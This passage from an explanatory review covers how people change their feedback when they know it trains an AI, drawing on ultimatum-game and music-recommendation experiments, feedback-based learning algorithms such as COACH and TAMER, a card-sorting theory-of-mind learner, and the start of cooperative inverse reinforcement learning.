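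A dislike of machine opponents doesn't explain it either, because people accepted offers from the AI about as often as offers from humans. In *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026), people who thought they were playing the ultimatum game against an AI made more economically rational choices. For a responder, that means accepting small offers, so a reaction to the opponent would probably have made the trainers accept more of them.

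The trainers may simply have given up a little money to earn more later. They received 5% of their earnings from one round, picked at random at the end of the session. Rejecting a $3 offer therefore cost them 15 cents if that round was picked, and each round had a 1 in 24 chance. The rate would rise to 15% in the follow-up session, so they could make up the loss if the AI had learned to make fair offers.

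To test this, Treiman and colleagues ran a second experiment that added a group of 107 people who were told that only other participants would face the AI. They still rejected more unfair offers than the control group (t(187) = 4.99, p < 0.001). So did the 127 people who expected to face the AI themselves (t(193) = 4.67, p < 0.001), and the two training groups did not differ detectably (p = 0.69). The gaps between the training groups and the control group were nearly twice as large as in the first experiment. This time the training groups also rejected more of the $4 offers, which the researchers had classed as fair.

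So people will give up a little money to train an AI they will never encounter. They may do it to help the strangers who will encounter it or, as the researchers suggest, because they hope strangers are doing the same for them. One could test the second motive by dropping the follow-up session altogether, so that nobody could expect a favour in return.

### What a learner would conclude from the rejections

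Suppose a learner applies the Boltzmann formula to each responder. Rejecting is worth 0 to her, and accepting x dollars is worth x − m, where m is the smallest offer she thinks worth taking. The probability that she accepts is then

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(x − m)))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the control group accepts 50% of $2 offers and 95% of $5 offers, while the trainers accept 35% and 95%. The learner fits m = $2.00 and β = 0.98 to the control group's choices, and m = $2.52 and β = 1.19 to the trainers' choices. It infers that the trainers hold out for 52 cents more and choose more reliably.

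Both conclusions are wrong. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so on average the groups wanted the same things from the game. In the extended formula, P(c) ∝ exp(β·[r(c) + κ·V(c)]), the difference belongs in the κ term, which lowers the value of accepting $2 by about 63 cents for a trainer and doesn't change the value of accepting $5. The first real experiment showed the same pattern as the invented numbers. Acceptance rose more steeply with the amount on offer among the trainers (p = 0.0018), so a Boltzmann learner that fits β would fit a higher value to them, making them seem more reliable. Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating people's reliability does more harm than underestimating it.

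How much the mistake about m matters depends on what the AI is for. If the AI will be a proposer, the mistake helps the trainers get what they presumably wanted. Given the fitted curves above, a program that maximises its average takings would offer $3.68 after learning from the control group and $4.04 after learning from the trainers. But an assistant built from the same data to bargain on people's behalf would turn down $2.25 for someone who would have been glad to take it.

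The trainers also had to guess how the AI would learn from their answers, because Treiman and colleagues never told them. It could learn to copy people's sense of fairness, or to find the lowest offer they would accept. The researchers expect people to punish low offers more if they are told that the AI aims to maximise its own winnings. In the extended formula, V would then differ more between accepting and rejecting, even though the offer was the same.

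### Strategy, habit or gut feeling

If the extended formula is right, people should go back to choosing based on the task alone once they hear their choices no longer train anything, as the woman with the tax question did in the earlier example.

In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) found across five experiments that people changed their behaviour to train an AI to make fair offers, whether or not they stood to benefit. The researchers then invited them to play again and told them that these choices would not train any AI. Those who had trained an AI the first time kept up their changed behaviour. The researchers conclude that it had become a habit.

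If that is right, a company can't accurately measure its users' tastes just by telling them that a session won't be used for training. The woman might keep marking down jokes for a while out of habit. A session recorded before anyone mentions training would be more reliable evidence than one recorded after training stops.

Persistence also raises doubt about whether the trainers were thinking ahead. In *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a news release from Washington University in St. Louis, Wouter Kool says that participants may not have been considering future consequences at all. The experiments did not ask people about their motives. Mentioning AI training may simply have brought out an existing tendency to reject unfair offers.

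In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) changed the game so that thinking ahead and gut feeling would favor different choices. The AI now learned to be a responder, and in a follow-up session it would answer proposals from the participants themselves or from others. To earn the most money, a participant should accept unfair offers, because she gets the money now and teaches the AI to accept low offers from her later. If it learns to accept $1 out of $10, she can keep $9, whereas an AI that accepts nothing below $4 leaves her $6. Over three experiments, people still rejected unfair offers.

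The researchers take this as a sign of intuition rather than deliberation. It counts against a strategic human who cares only about her own winnings, since for her V favours accepting. But someone could also think hard about the future and decide that an AI ought to stand up to unfair proposers, even if she is one of them. Rejection fits both explanations, and correcting for κ·V would require knowing which applies. If people reject by intuition, there is no real V to estimate, because they are reacting reflexively to the word "training".

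The same team's latest experiments, in *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), again suggest that thinking about the training affects how people play. Some participants could decide whether their choices would train an AI for future participants, and could read how this would work. Most agreed to the training, and most skipped the reading. Those who agreed without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing about any training, while those who read the information rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, a long disclosure had about the same effect as a short one, and people spent about as long reading it.

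If knowing about the training automatically changed people's behavior, those who agreed without reading should have changed theirs too. But people chose whether to read, and those who did may already have cared more about fairness or AI. The result is also somewhat hard to reconcile with the 2023 experiments, where a line in the instructions and a reminder in every round were enough to change behavior. Perhaps those reminders had the same effect as reading did in the later study.

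A mixture of readers and non-readers is harder for a learner to handle than a population in which everyone has changed in the same way. In the worked example, a single value of m fitted to both groups would fall between $2.00 and $2.52 and would describe neither group accurately. All of this ultimatum-game evidence comes from one team, and nobody seems to have replicated it independently yet.

### Shaping a playlist

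A different team looked at people who want better service from an algorithm. Sarah Cen, Andrew Ilyas and their colleagues, whose paper *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* supplied the earlier Instagram example, begin with two models of a user. At step t the platform plays a song Zₜ, the user responds with some behaviour Bₜ, such as listening for 50 seconds and clicking "like", and she gets a payoff U(Zₜ, Bₜ). The *naive user* picks whatever is best for her now:

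Bₜ = the B that maximises U(Zₜ, B)

The *strategic user* chooses a policy π for responding to songs, and looks ahead over all T steps:

π = the policy that maximises E[U(Z₁, B₁) + U(Z₂, B₂) + … + U(Z_T, B_T)]

E stands for the average she expects, given her belief about how the algorithm turns her behaviour into later songs. At T = 1 there is no later song to influence, so the strategic user behaves like the naive one. Neither user makes random mistakes, so the naive user is a literal human with a very large β. For the strategic user, the payoff from the current song corresponds to r in the extended formula, the later payoffs correspond to V, and κ is 1.

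Suppose a user gets a value of 2 from hearing a song to the end and 0 from skipping it. She thinks that listening will bring only similar songs, which will bore her and be worth 0 each, and that skipping will bring other songs worth 1 each. With two steps in all, listening gives her a total of 2 and skipping gives her 1, so she listens. With four steps, listening still gives her 2 but skipping gives her 3, so she skips a song she likes. If she instead believes that the algorithm learns only from likes, she can hear the song to the end without pressing the like button and get a total of 5 over the four steps.

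The models also show that it is odd to treat a like as simple evidence of enjoyment. If clicking "like" doesn't make a song more pleasant to hear, the naive user has no reason to click, and a user who does click is probably trying to communicate something.

Nobody can see U, but an experiment can distinguish the models, because a naive user's behaviour stays the same whatever she believes about the algorithm and however far ahead it will matter. Cen and colleagues built a music player and recruited 750 people to use it, keeping 657 after removing technical failures, inattentive participants and extreme outliers. They told half the participants that the player would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end, and the other half that the study was about what music people in general like. Everyone then had a five-minute warm-up session, with instructions to behave as they would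 on Spotify or Pandora. Before a second five-minute session, the researchers told a third of them that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, a third that it would give more weight to listening time, and a third nothing new.

The player actually chose songs at random in both sessions. Otherwise, people who behaved differently would soon have heard different music, and the researchers could not have separated the effect of people's beliefs from the effect of the songs.

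People's beliefs about the algorithm changed how they used the player. Those who thought it was tracking likes and dislikes used these buttons for 11.7 songs on average, against 6.4 for those who thought it was tracking listening time. The paper's abstract gives the ratio as 1.9. People who were told nothing new about the algorithm fell in between. Separately, the promise of recommendations added 3.6 likes and dislikes, 3.0 skips within the first five seconds of a song and 6.9 clicks on other controls, and it shortened the time people spent on each song.

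People who expected recommendations seem to have hurried through songs to give the algorithm more information. The songs came at random from the same pool for everyone, so there is no reason to think these people liked the music less, but a learner that took listening time as a measure of enjoyment would underestimate how much they enjoyed it. A platform testing a new algorithm could instead overestimate enjoyment. If users start clicking "like" more often, they may be enjoying the new recommendations, or they may dislike them and be trying to steer the algorithm elsewhere.

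People in experiments sometimes do what they think the researcher hopes to see, and telling participants that an algorithm tracks their likes is close to asking for likes. The best evidence against this explanation is the effect of promising recommendations. Each participant saw only one description of the study's purpose, so it was hard to guess what the researchers were comparing. Neither description said which behaviour the player recorded, and no instruction mentioned controls such as pause and back, yet people who expected recommendations clicked those controls more.

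Cen and colleagues also note that people who heard about listening time used the like button less, although their instructions said nothing about likes. This is weaker evidence, since telling people to watch one signal hints that the others matter less. They add that the promise of recommendations made people under 35 skip more and older people click more on other controls. They think a wish to please would not differ by age in this way, but younger and older people might have different ideas of what a helpful participant does.

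One result fits the strategic model less well. If people adapt to the algorithm because they want good recommendations, information about the algorithm should have the most effect on those who expect recommendations, but it affected everyone about equally. The researchers suggest that participants brought habits and assumptions from real music services. Alternatively, people who expected no recommendations may have been trying to help the study learn what the public likes. They would then be pedagogic humans, and the algorithm would still be wrong to treat them as literal ones.

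A survey at the end asked whether participants ever try to "talk" to their algorithms or hide things from them on real platforms. About 47% described doing so, 28% did not, and the rest gave unclear answers. These figures are rough. The question included examples of the behaviour, which may have prompted people to agree. ChatGPT sorted the answers in ten sessions, and the share it put in the first group had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

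The individual answers are more useful than the percentages. One person gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, because they liked the band and wanted more punk. Another sometimes withholds a thumbs-up from a song they like, because they don't want a feed full of similar artists. Someone else leaves videos playing in an empty room to make their tastes harder for YouTube to predict. A learner could not correct for this by giving every like a little less weight, because some likes are stronger evidence of enjoyment than they seem, some are weaker, and some are meant to confuse it.

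### How far the experiments reach

The trainers in the ultimatum game gave up money for a fairer AI, even one that only other people would meet. The music listeners mostly wanted better songs for themselves. Both motives enter the extended formula through V, but they have different practical consequences. A listener who expects nothing from the algorithm has little reason to adapt to it. In the music experiment, the promise of recommendations affected the likes and dislikes of people who used music services several times a week more than those of people who rarely used them. Even an anonymous annotator who will never use the product has a reason to adjust her answers if she cares how the AI treats strangers. Fairness is also an unusually agreeable motive. Lauren Treiman warns in the university's release that other people might have different agendas, and annotators with conflicting aims may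 give false answers to get their way.

The stakes were very small. Given the 1 in 24 chance of payment, rejecting an unfair offer cost a participant less than a cent on average, and skipping a good song meant missing a few minutes of pleasure. Other ultimatum-game studies have found that people accept unfair offers more often when more money is at stake, so the trainers might have rejected fewer offers if a week's wages had been at stake. On the other hand, they had only a vague promise that their choices would affect some AI. Someone whose own assistant changes from one day to the next has far more to gain by steering it.

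Participants in both sets of experiments also had to trust that they were training an algorithm. The offers and songs did not depend on anything they did, so nobody could see the AI become fairer or the playlist improve. Real users can see what happens after they click and revise their beliefs about the algorithm. They may also change their feedback as the algorithm improves, which these experiments could not show because the sequence of offers was fixed and the playlist was random.

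### Evidence from outside the laboratory

The best-known real case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations. Users taught it to make racist and antisemitic remarks, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. Tay shows that some people will exploit a system they know is learning from them. But there was no comparison group of users who thought the chatbot couldn't learn, so we can't tell from this case how much awareness changed the average user's behaviour.

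In August 2020 Unsplash, a website for free stock photographs, released 25,000 of its images for uses that included training commercial AI. *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) compared photographers who had work in this dataset with those who did not. Affected photographers left the site at a higher rate than usual, and those who stayed uploaded about 40% fewer images a month. Professionals reacted more strongly than amateurs, and people with several images in the dataset reacted almost twice as strongly as those with one. The effect grew about two years later, when image generators became widely known. Photographers whose Instagram accounts the researchers could follow did not show the same change there, so they had not simply given up photography.

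Unsplash released nature photographs that its editors had already selected for display, rather than a random sample, so their creators may have differed from other contributors. But the two groups had behaved similarly before the release, according to *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, an article from Esade, the business school where one of the researchers works. It also reports that affected photographers were three times as likely to join a paid tier of the site that bars AI training. Nobody asked them why, but that choice is hard to explain unless many knew about the training and objected to it.

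The photographers were trying to protect their work from a possible competitor, not to teach an AI what they liked. But they could choose to give the learner nothing, an option that the choice sets in the Boltzmann examples leave out. A learner that receives only the remaining uploads or clicks has no record of the people who objected most. Peukert and colleagues found that the variety and novelty of new images fell more because of changes in who contributed than because of changes in what each person uploaded.

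Other people might withdraw too if they could. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) draws on interviews to describe "reluctant data contributors", who would take their data out of AI training sets if they had enough information and a real choice. One of them, Maddie, had realised that her public research blogs were now training data and felt she had no say. These are stated intentions, though, and people don't always act on them.

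There is even less evidence about the people who matter most for RLHF. There seems to be no solid field study of whether chatbot users rate answers differently when they know their ratings train the model, or whether employees work differently when their activity trains an AI. A chatbot company could test the effect on ratings by telling a random sample of new users that their ratings will not be used for training, keeping that promise, and comparing how they and other users rate the same answers. The users would have to be new because people who have already spent months training a chatbot may keep rating as if they still were, if the ultimatum-game results carry over.

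## Feedback that depends on what the learner already does: a virtual dog and a card-sorting task

People also adjust their feedback to how well the learner is already doing. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this by asking people on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, to train a virtual dog. The dog had to cross a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. The researchers told each participant that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good", and showed examples. A bad dog walked straight over the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

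After every step, participants moved a slider between punishment (scolding and a mild electric shock) and reward (praise and treats). The researchers scored the slider's position from −50 to +50, with 0 for doing nothing. Each dog crossed the grid three times. It behaved as described on the first two crossings. On the third, every dog took the detour, whatever feedback it had received. The researchers compared ratings of the first step of the third crossing, which was the same step from the same square in all three groups.

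| What the dog had done before | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Walked over the green squares ("bad") | +9.8 | +24 |
| Taken the detour ("alright") | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Taken the shortest route ("good") | −10.8 | −18 |

Ratings for the bad dog differed from those for each of the other two dogs (p < 0.01 for both), but ratings for the alright and good dogs did not differ detectably.

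A fixed reward for the step can't explain this. All three groups had the same goal for the dog. If their ratings depended only on how good the step was, the Boltzmann formula would predict the same mix of praise and blame in each group. As in the joke example, no positive β would turn a tendency to praise into a tendency to blame.

The reward-rational scheme of Jeon and colleagues can partly explain the result, because it treats a punishment as a preference for what the person had expected instead. The detour is an improvement to someone who expected the dog to trample the green squares, but a disappointment to someone who expected the shortest route. But applying the scheme requires knowing what the person expected.

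### Better or worse than usual

MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that people expect the learner to do what it usually does. They model ratings with the *advantage function*, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is the situation and a is the action. Q(s, a) is the total reward that follows if the learner takes action a now and then continues with its present policy. (The Q-values in the Boltzmann model assumed optimal behaviour afterwards.) V(s) is the total that follows if the learner uses its present policy for this step too, so it is the average of Q over the actions, weighted by how often the learner takes each one. The advantage is therefore how much better or worse an action is than the learner's usual behaviour. (V(s) is not the V(c) of the extended formula.)

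Suppose a learner can choose among three actions with total values of 0, 5 and 10. It already behaves perfectly in every other situation, so these values stay the same as it improves in this one.

| Learner | How often it takes the actions worth 0, 5 and 10 | V(s) | Advantage of the three actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 90%, 5%, 5% | 0.75 | −0.75, +4.25, +9.25 |
| Middling | 5%, 90%, 5% | 5 | −5, 0, +5 |
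| Good | 5%, 5%, 90% | 9.25 | −9.25, −4.25, +0.75 |

A poor learner gets praise of 4.25 for the middle action, and a good learner gets blame of the same size. A trainer who rates actions this way can encourage a half-right action at first and discourage it once the learner can do better. Her praise for the best action also shrinks from 9.25 to 0.75 as the learner improves, and it reaches zero when the learner always takes that action. She can then stop giving feedback without having to switch the learner from training to normal use.

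The advantage function correctly predicts praise for the bad dog and blame for the good one, but it is wrong about the alright dog. That dog usually took the detour, so the detour's advantage was about zero, yet participants gave the alright dog the lowest mean rating of all. They had already watched it take the detour twice and may have lost patience when it didn't improve. Or people may judge a step partly against the route they want and partly against the dog's past behaviour.

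The experiment also doesn't show whether participants were thinking about the dog's future behavior. A strategic trainer would praise the bad dog's detour to stop it going back to the green squares, but someone who was just pleasantly surprised might give the same rating.

Either way, a chatbot that learned from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks could misread them. A mediocre answer might collect praise while the chatbot was poor and blame after it improved, and a learner that assumed a fixed reward would take the change for noise. If the advantage function is right, comparing two answers to the same question avoids this problem, because V(s) cancels:

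A(s, a) − A(s, b) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)

This is a point in favour of the comparisons used in RLHF. It would not help with the woman who marks down jokes, because she expects her feedback to affect the chatbot differently for the two answers, so the effects don't cancel.

### Feeding ratings straight into the policy

MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea and called it COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. In an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, the actor is the policy and the critic is a second component that estimates how much better or worse each step went than expected. That estimate is an estimate of the advantage. If people's ratings already measure the advantage, the algorithm can do without a critic and use the ratings directly:

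Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

The symbol θ stands for the adjustable numbers that determine the policy, Δθ for the change in them, f for the rating and α for a small step size. π(s, a) is the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to change θ to raise that probability fastest. Praise therefore makes the action more likely and blame makes it less likely. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for the learner collecting more ratings for actions it takes more often.

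Suppose the poor learner in the table has one adjustable score per action and chooses among the actions by the Boltzmann formula. On average, each update changes an action's score in proportion to the action's probability times its advantage. That gives −0.675 for the worst action, +0.21 for the middle one and +0.46 for the best. The learner moves away from its bad habit and towards both alternatives, but about twice as fast towards the best. As it improves, the trainer's ratings change, and the middle action's score starts to fall.

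For COACH to converge, the average rating has to equal Q(s, a) − v(s), where v(s) can depend on the situation but not on the action. The average update then points in the direction that increases the total expected reward fastest, and the policy reaches a local optimum, where no small change would improve it. Setting v(s) equal to V(s) gives the advantage. A trainer who takes five points off every rating does no harm on average, because the probabilities of the actions always add up to 1, so the effects of the deductions cancel out. The harsh ratings of the alright dog would therefore not mislead COACH if people were equally harsh about every other step from that square. The published comparison covers only one step, so it can't show whether they were.

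MacGlashan and colleagues point out that a trainer would have to read the learner's policy directly to give exactly these ratings. In practice, she estimates it from what the learner does.

Trainers may instead report the immediate reward of each step, or mark each action right or wrong. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) find that COACH can settle on a poor policy with either kind of feedback, because it ignores how much less a later reward is worth than an immediate one. Suppose one route gives a reward of 4 now and 10 at the next step, while another gives 10 now and nothing later. If a reward one step away counts half as much as one now, the first route is worth 9 and the second 10. With immediate rewards as ratings, COACH would count the first route as 14 and the second as 10, and so learn the wrong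 one.

Their variant, E-COACH, gives less weight to ratings from later in an episode. They prove that it converges for these two kinds of rating and for advantages. In a simulated grid world, it collected high rewards with all three. But the simulated trainers followed the formulas exactly, and the dog experiment suggests that people don't follow any of them.

### A robot that forgot what it had learned

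MacGlashan and colleagues also tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose among five movements every 33 milliseconds, and the trainer sent ratings of −1, +1 or +4 with a Nintendo Wii controller. To allow for the trainer's reaction time, COACH applied each rating to what the robot had been doing about 0.2 seconds earlier. Nobody can rate 30 decisions a second, so COACH also applied the rating to earlier movements, with decreasing weight. For a rating of +1 or −1, the weight halved about every half second. For +4, it took nearly four minutes to halve, so the trainer could reward a long sequence of movements at once.

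The robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes. For one of them, the trainer used a technique from animal training. The trainer taught the robot to follow a pink ball, led it to a cylinder with the ball, and then gave feedback of +4. Afterwards, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

The researchers tested TAMER ("training an agent manually via evaluative reinforcement"), an older method by Knox and Stone, on the same tasks. TAMER treats every rating as a measurement of a fixed score for that action in that situation and picks the action with the highest predicted score. It learned the three simpler behaviours but not the two that the trainer taught in parts, and it kept forgetting what it had learned.

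To show why, the researchers trained the TAMER robot to stay still when it saw the ball and to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. They used many quick rewards to teach it to stay still, and TAMER added these together. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once, and it drove forward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the predicted score was 8 for staying and 5 for driving. TAMER treats a single reward of 1 as evidence that staying is worth much less than 8. If the new reward moves the score halfway from 8 to 1, it falls to 4.5, and driving becomes the better choice. In COACH, by contrast, any positive reward for staying makes staying more likely.

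A learner that assumes a fixed score can therefore lose what it has learned when its trainer praises it less as it improves, as people ordinarily do. But the robot trial was more a demonstration than a test, because the trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately gave the kind of feedback that COACH expects. In a 2021 survey, *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues note that these algorithms converge only when the feedback matches the kind they assume. Trainers also differ, since some mostly reward correct actions and ignore wrong ones, while others mostly punish. In one experiment, the meaning of a trainer's silence depended on what the researchers had told the trainers about it.

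Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, adapted COACH to neural networks. Their agent learned tasks in the video game *Minecraft* from screen pixels, with 10 to 15 minutes of human feedback. The theory behind their update rule requires the agent to choose actions at random in proportion to their probabilities. They made it always take the most probable action instead, because a trainer who sees a jumble of actions can't easily tell what the agent has learned.

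The agent also stores rated stretches of play and learns from them repeatedly. The algorithm adjusts for changes in how likely the agent is to take each action, but not for changes in how the trainer would rate that action. Praise for a beginner's half-right move can therefore keep influencing the agent even when the trainer would now criticise it.

### Praise as a message

The dog experiment shows that ratings depend on the learner's past behaviour, but it doesn't show how people think a rating works. A trainer might see a biscuit as a reward that the dog will try to get again, or as a message that the step was right. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) uses a task designed so that trainers would give different feedback depending on which view they held.

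The task takes place on a grid of nine tiles. A dog starts in the bottom left corner and has to follow a path up and then right to a house, without entering a garden of four tiles. Praising every step along the path makes sense if praise is a message telling the dog it is doing the right thing, but it can backfire if the dog treats praise as a reward to maximize. Suppose a trainer gives 0.5 for every step on the path, in either direction, and 1 for entering the house. A round ends after ten steps or when the dog enters the house. Going straight to the house takes four steps and earns 2.5, while pacing up and down the path for nine steps and going in on the tenth earns 5.5. A dog that wanted as much reward as possible would therefore wait until the last step to go in. Ho and colleagues call such a loop a *positive reward cycle*, and a trainer who thought of praise as a reward to maximize would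 avoid creating one.

In the first experiment, 39 people rated 24 separate steps, each by a different dog. The researchers also asked them which combinations of scolding and praise a dog would find worthwhile overall. Judged by those answers, 36 of the 39 had created at least one positive reward cycle. About two-fifths praised any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction. In a follow-up with 80 people, half could give only physical feedback, such as shocks and biscuits, and half only verbal feedback. The results were nearly the same, with 36 of 40 people in one group and 35 of 40 in the other creating cycles.

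In the last set of experiments, participants trained algorithms that actually learned from them. Each of the three studies had 180 participants. The algorithm appeared as a dog in two studies and as a four-year-old boy in the third. Some algorithms treated ratings as evidence about which actions the trainer wanted, while others were built to maximise reward. People taught both kinds to stay on the path, but only the first kind reliably learned to finish the task. People tended to find algorithms harder to train when they were better at maximising reward.

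Participants who trained reward-seeking learners could watch them pace, yet they did not reduce their praise for steps along the path any more than the other participants did. So people may watch a learner closely and still hold on to a wrong idea of how it learns. In the extended formula, V(c) depends on that idea. A learner that assumed its trainer had correctly predicted the effect of her praise would conclude that she wanted it to pace.

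People who receive punishment also seem to look for a message in it. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless but communicative punishment to work as well as a harmful one.

In another experiment, Ho and colleagues programmed a virtual dog to improve over several game days regardless of what its trainer did, and then to perform perfectly for seven days in a row. The 41 trainers gradually reduced their praise for correct steps along the path, but on the next day it still averaged about 0.43 on a scale from −1 to 1. The advantage function predicts no praise for these steps, because the advantage of an action that the learner always takes is zero.

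This fits the odd result for the alright dog. In both experiments, people seem to base their feedback on both whether a step is right and how it compares with what the learner did before. The detour was wrong, so it earned blame unless the dog had previously done worse. Correct steps still earned some praise after they had become routine.

COACH's other assumption, that the trainer knows the learner's current policy, had more support. In a shorter version of the experiment, participants rated the dog's ability after each day, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.95 with its true ability. They judged its day-to-day improvement less accurately, with a correlation of 0.44. But they had an easier job than a teacher who has to judge what a learner has understood, because the dog had only nine tiles to walk on and they saw every step.

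### What the teacher thinks the learner knows

*What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) drops the assumption that the teacher knows what the learner knows. Its learner has a *second-order theory of mind*. A theory of mind is the ability to work out what someone else believes, and a second-order one includes what they believe about another's beliefs. The learner keeps track of what it knows and, separately, of what its teacher thinks it knows.

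The teacher in their task has to convey a rule for sorting cards into two bins. Each card has a colour, a fill, a number and a shape, each with three possible values. A rule uses one of these features. For example, red cards go in bin 1, blue cards go in bin 2, and green cards can go in either. There are 24 possible rules. The teacher places a card, the learner makes a short statement about what it believes, and they repeat this until the teacher tries to end the session. The session ends only if the learner has worked out the rule.

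Some cards narrow down the rule much more than others. If the teacher puts a red card in bin 1, 16 of the 24 rules remain possible. Putting an identical card there rules out nothing more. But if she puts an otherwise identical blue card in bin 2, only nine rules remain. Three of them use colour. The other six use fill, number or shape, and remain possible only because they let cards with the value that both cards share go in either bin.

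Callaghan and colleagues expect two biases to interfere with teaching. The *representativeness heuristic* is the habit of judging how likely something is by how much it resembles a typical case. It leads the teacher to keep showing red and blue cards, which resemble the rule, and to forget that the learner may still suspect shape or number, so she misjudges what it concludes from her cards. *Confirmation bias* is the tendency to look for what fits one's existing beliefs. It leads her to expect the learner to talk about red and blue, and to misjudge what it knows when it mentions diamonds.

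To detect a false belief, the learner keeps several models of the teacher, each of which assumes a different level of bias. Each model predicts which card she will place next, and the learner gives more weight to the models that predict correctly. Each model also estimates what the teacher thinks the learner knows. The learner compares that estimate with what it actually knows and speaks up when the gap is large enough.

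Normally, the learner makes a single *confidence statement*, such as "I think the Class is Shape", where "class" means the feature that the rule uses. When it detects a false belief, it first makes an *understanding statement*, such as "It seems like you want me to know the Class is Shape", and then adds that the class could still be, for example, fill. This tells the teacher that the learner understands what she is trying to teach but has not yet ruled out the alternative.

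The learner ended up assigning 99% probability to the correct teacher model when the simulated teacher was biased, and 90% when she was unbiased. But it also made a wrong understanding statement to the unbiased teacher, saying that she seemed to want squiggles in bin 1 when she was teaching that diamonds go there.

### Better cards, but not clearly better beliefs

Callaghan and colleagues recruited 35 people to teach in person and analysed the results of 30, excluding three who had misunderstood the task and two whose software had failed. Each participant taught three learners, in varying order. One had the second-order theory of mind. The other two had no model of the teacher and could make only confidence statements. So that these two would not say less than the first, one made two statements whenever the second-order model would have called for two, and the other made two at random times.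 Participants earned up to an extra dollar for ending the session as soon as the learner knew the rule.

The main measure was how informative each card was to the learner, compared with the best card available at that point. After the learner made two statements, people placed more informative cards for the second-order learner than for either of the others (p < 0.003 for both). The understanding statement therefore seems to help beyond the effect of an extra sentence. After a single statement, people placed more informative cards for the second-order learner and for the one that copied its timing than for the one with random timing. This suggests that the timing of the learner's statements also matters.

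The other results were weaker. People needed fewer cards to end a session with the second-order learner than with the one that copied its timing (p < 0.044), but the overall test across the three learners was not significant (p < 0.082). They also tried to end sessions too early somewhat less often, but this difference was not significant either. Callaghan and colleagues detected no difference in how long people thought about each card, how long sessions took, or how many cards people placed after the learner already knew the rule. People rated the second-order learner's feedback as more useful (3.62 on average, against 3.14 for each of the others). But they did not find it significantly more relevant, or the teaching significantly more pleasant, and they were no more confident that they understood what the learner knew. Many wrote that the learners were equally easy to teach or that they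 could not tell them apart.

The method is based on the idea that teachers choose poor cards because they are wrong about what the learner knows, and that correcting this belief will improve their choices. The cards did improve, but the measures most closely tied to the belief hardly did. Teachers with a more accurate idea of the learner's knowledge should make fewer early attempts to end the session and place fewer unnecessary cards once the learner knows the rule. It was uncertain whether early attempts became less frequent, and teachers did not place fewer unnecessary cards. The statement may simply have named an alternative that the teacher had forgotten to rule out. Asking teachers after each card what they thought the learner knew would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

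With only 30 people and many measures, the study could easily have missed modest effects, and some results near the threshold may be due to chance. The participants were volunteers from a university's pool, with an average age of 26. The researchers chose two biases in advance and built them into the learner, but real teachers have many others. The method would also be hard to scale up, because the learner has to track beliefs about beliefs, and the number of combinations grows quickly. This is manageable with 24 rules, but there is no similar list of everything a chatbot user might want.

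The participants also had good reason to be honest, since the researchers gave them a rule to teach and paid them more for teaching it efficiently. The learner did not have to infer the participants' own preferences. The woman who marks down a good joke may know that the chatbot can tell jokes, but her belief is about what it will do after her click. The card-sorting learner does not model beliefs of this kind, so it could not detect a mistaken one.

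## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning: both sides know the robot is learning

The card-sorting learner tracked its teacher's beliefs, but she was teaching a rule that researchers had given her. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the robot has to learn what the person herself wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this as a game in which both players get the same payoff. Only the person knows what earns it, and both plan with this in mind. Many later papers call such games *assistance games*.

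Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two flaws in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The first is that the robot adopts the person's reward function as its own, so a robot that watched someone make coffee every morning would try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by having the robot maximise her reward instead. The second flaw is harder to fix. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that she makes her coffee efficiently while the robot watches, which is a poor way to teach. She would teach it better by explaining the steps, showing it where the spare coffee is, and letting it try.

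### The parts of the game

The paper's main example is about making office supplies.

| Part of the game | Symbol | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| States of the world | S | How many paperclips and staples the person has, and which round it is |
| The person's actions | Aᴴ | Make two items, in any mix |
| The robot's actions | Aᴿ | Make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each |
| Transition rule, giving the probability of each next state | T | New items join the stock |
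| Reward parameter, which only the person sees | θ, from a set Θ | How much she prefers paperclips, from 0 to 1 |
| Shared reward function | R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) | θ for each paperclip and 1 − θ for each staple |
| Starting probabilities | P₀ | Every θ is equally likely |
| Discount factor | γ | 1, so later rewards count in full |

Both players know everything in the table except θ, which only the person knows. They see each other's actions. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, and the best pair earns the highest expected total reward. The game doesn't reward teaching or learning directly, but they increase the total reward because a robot that knows more about θ can do more for the person.

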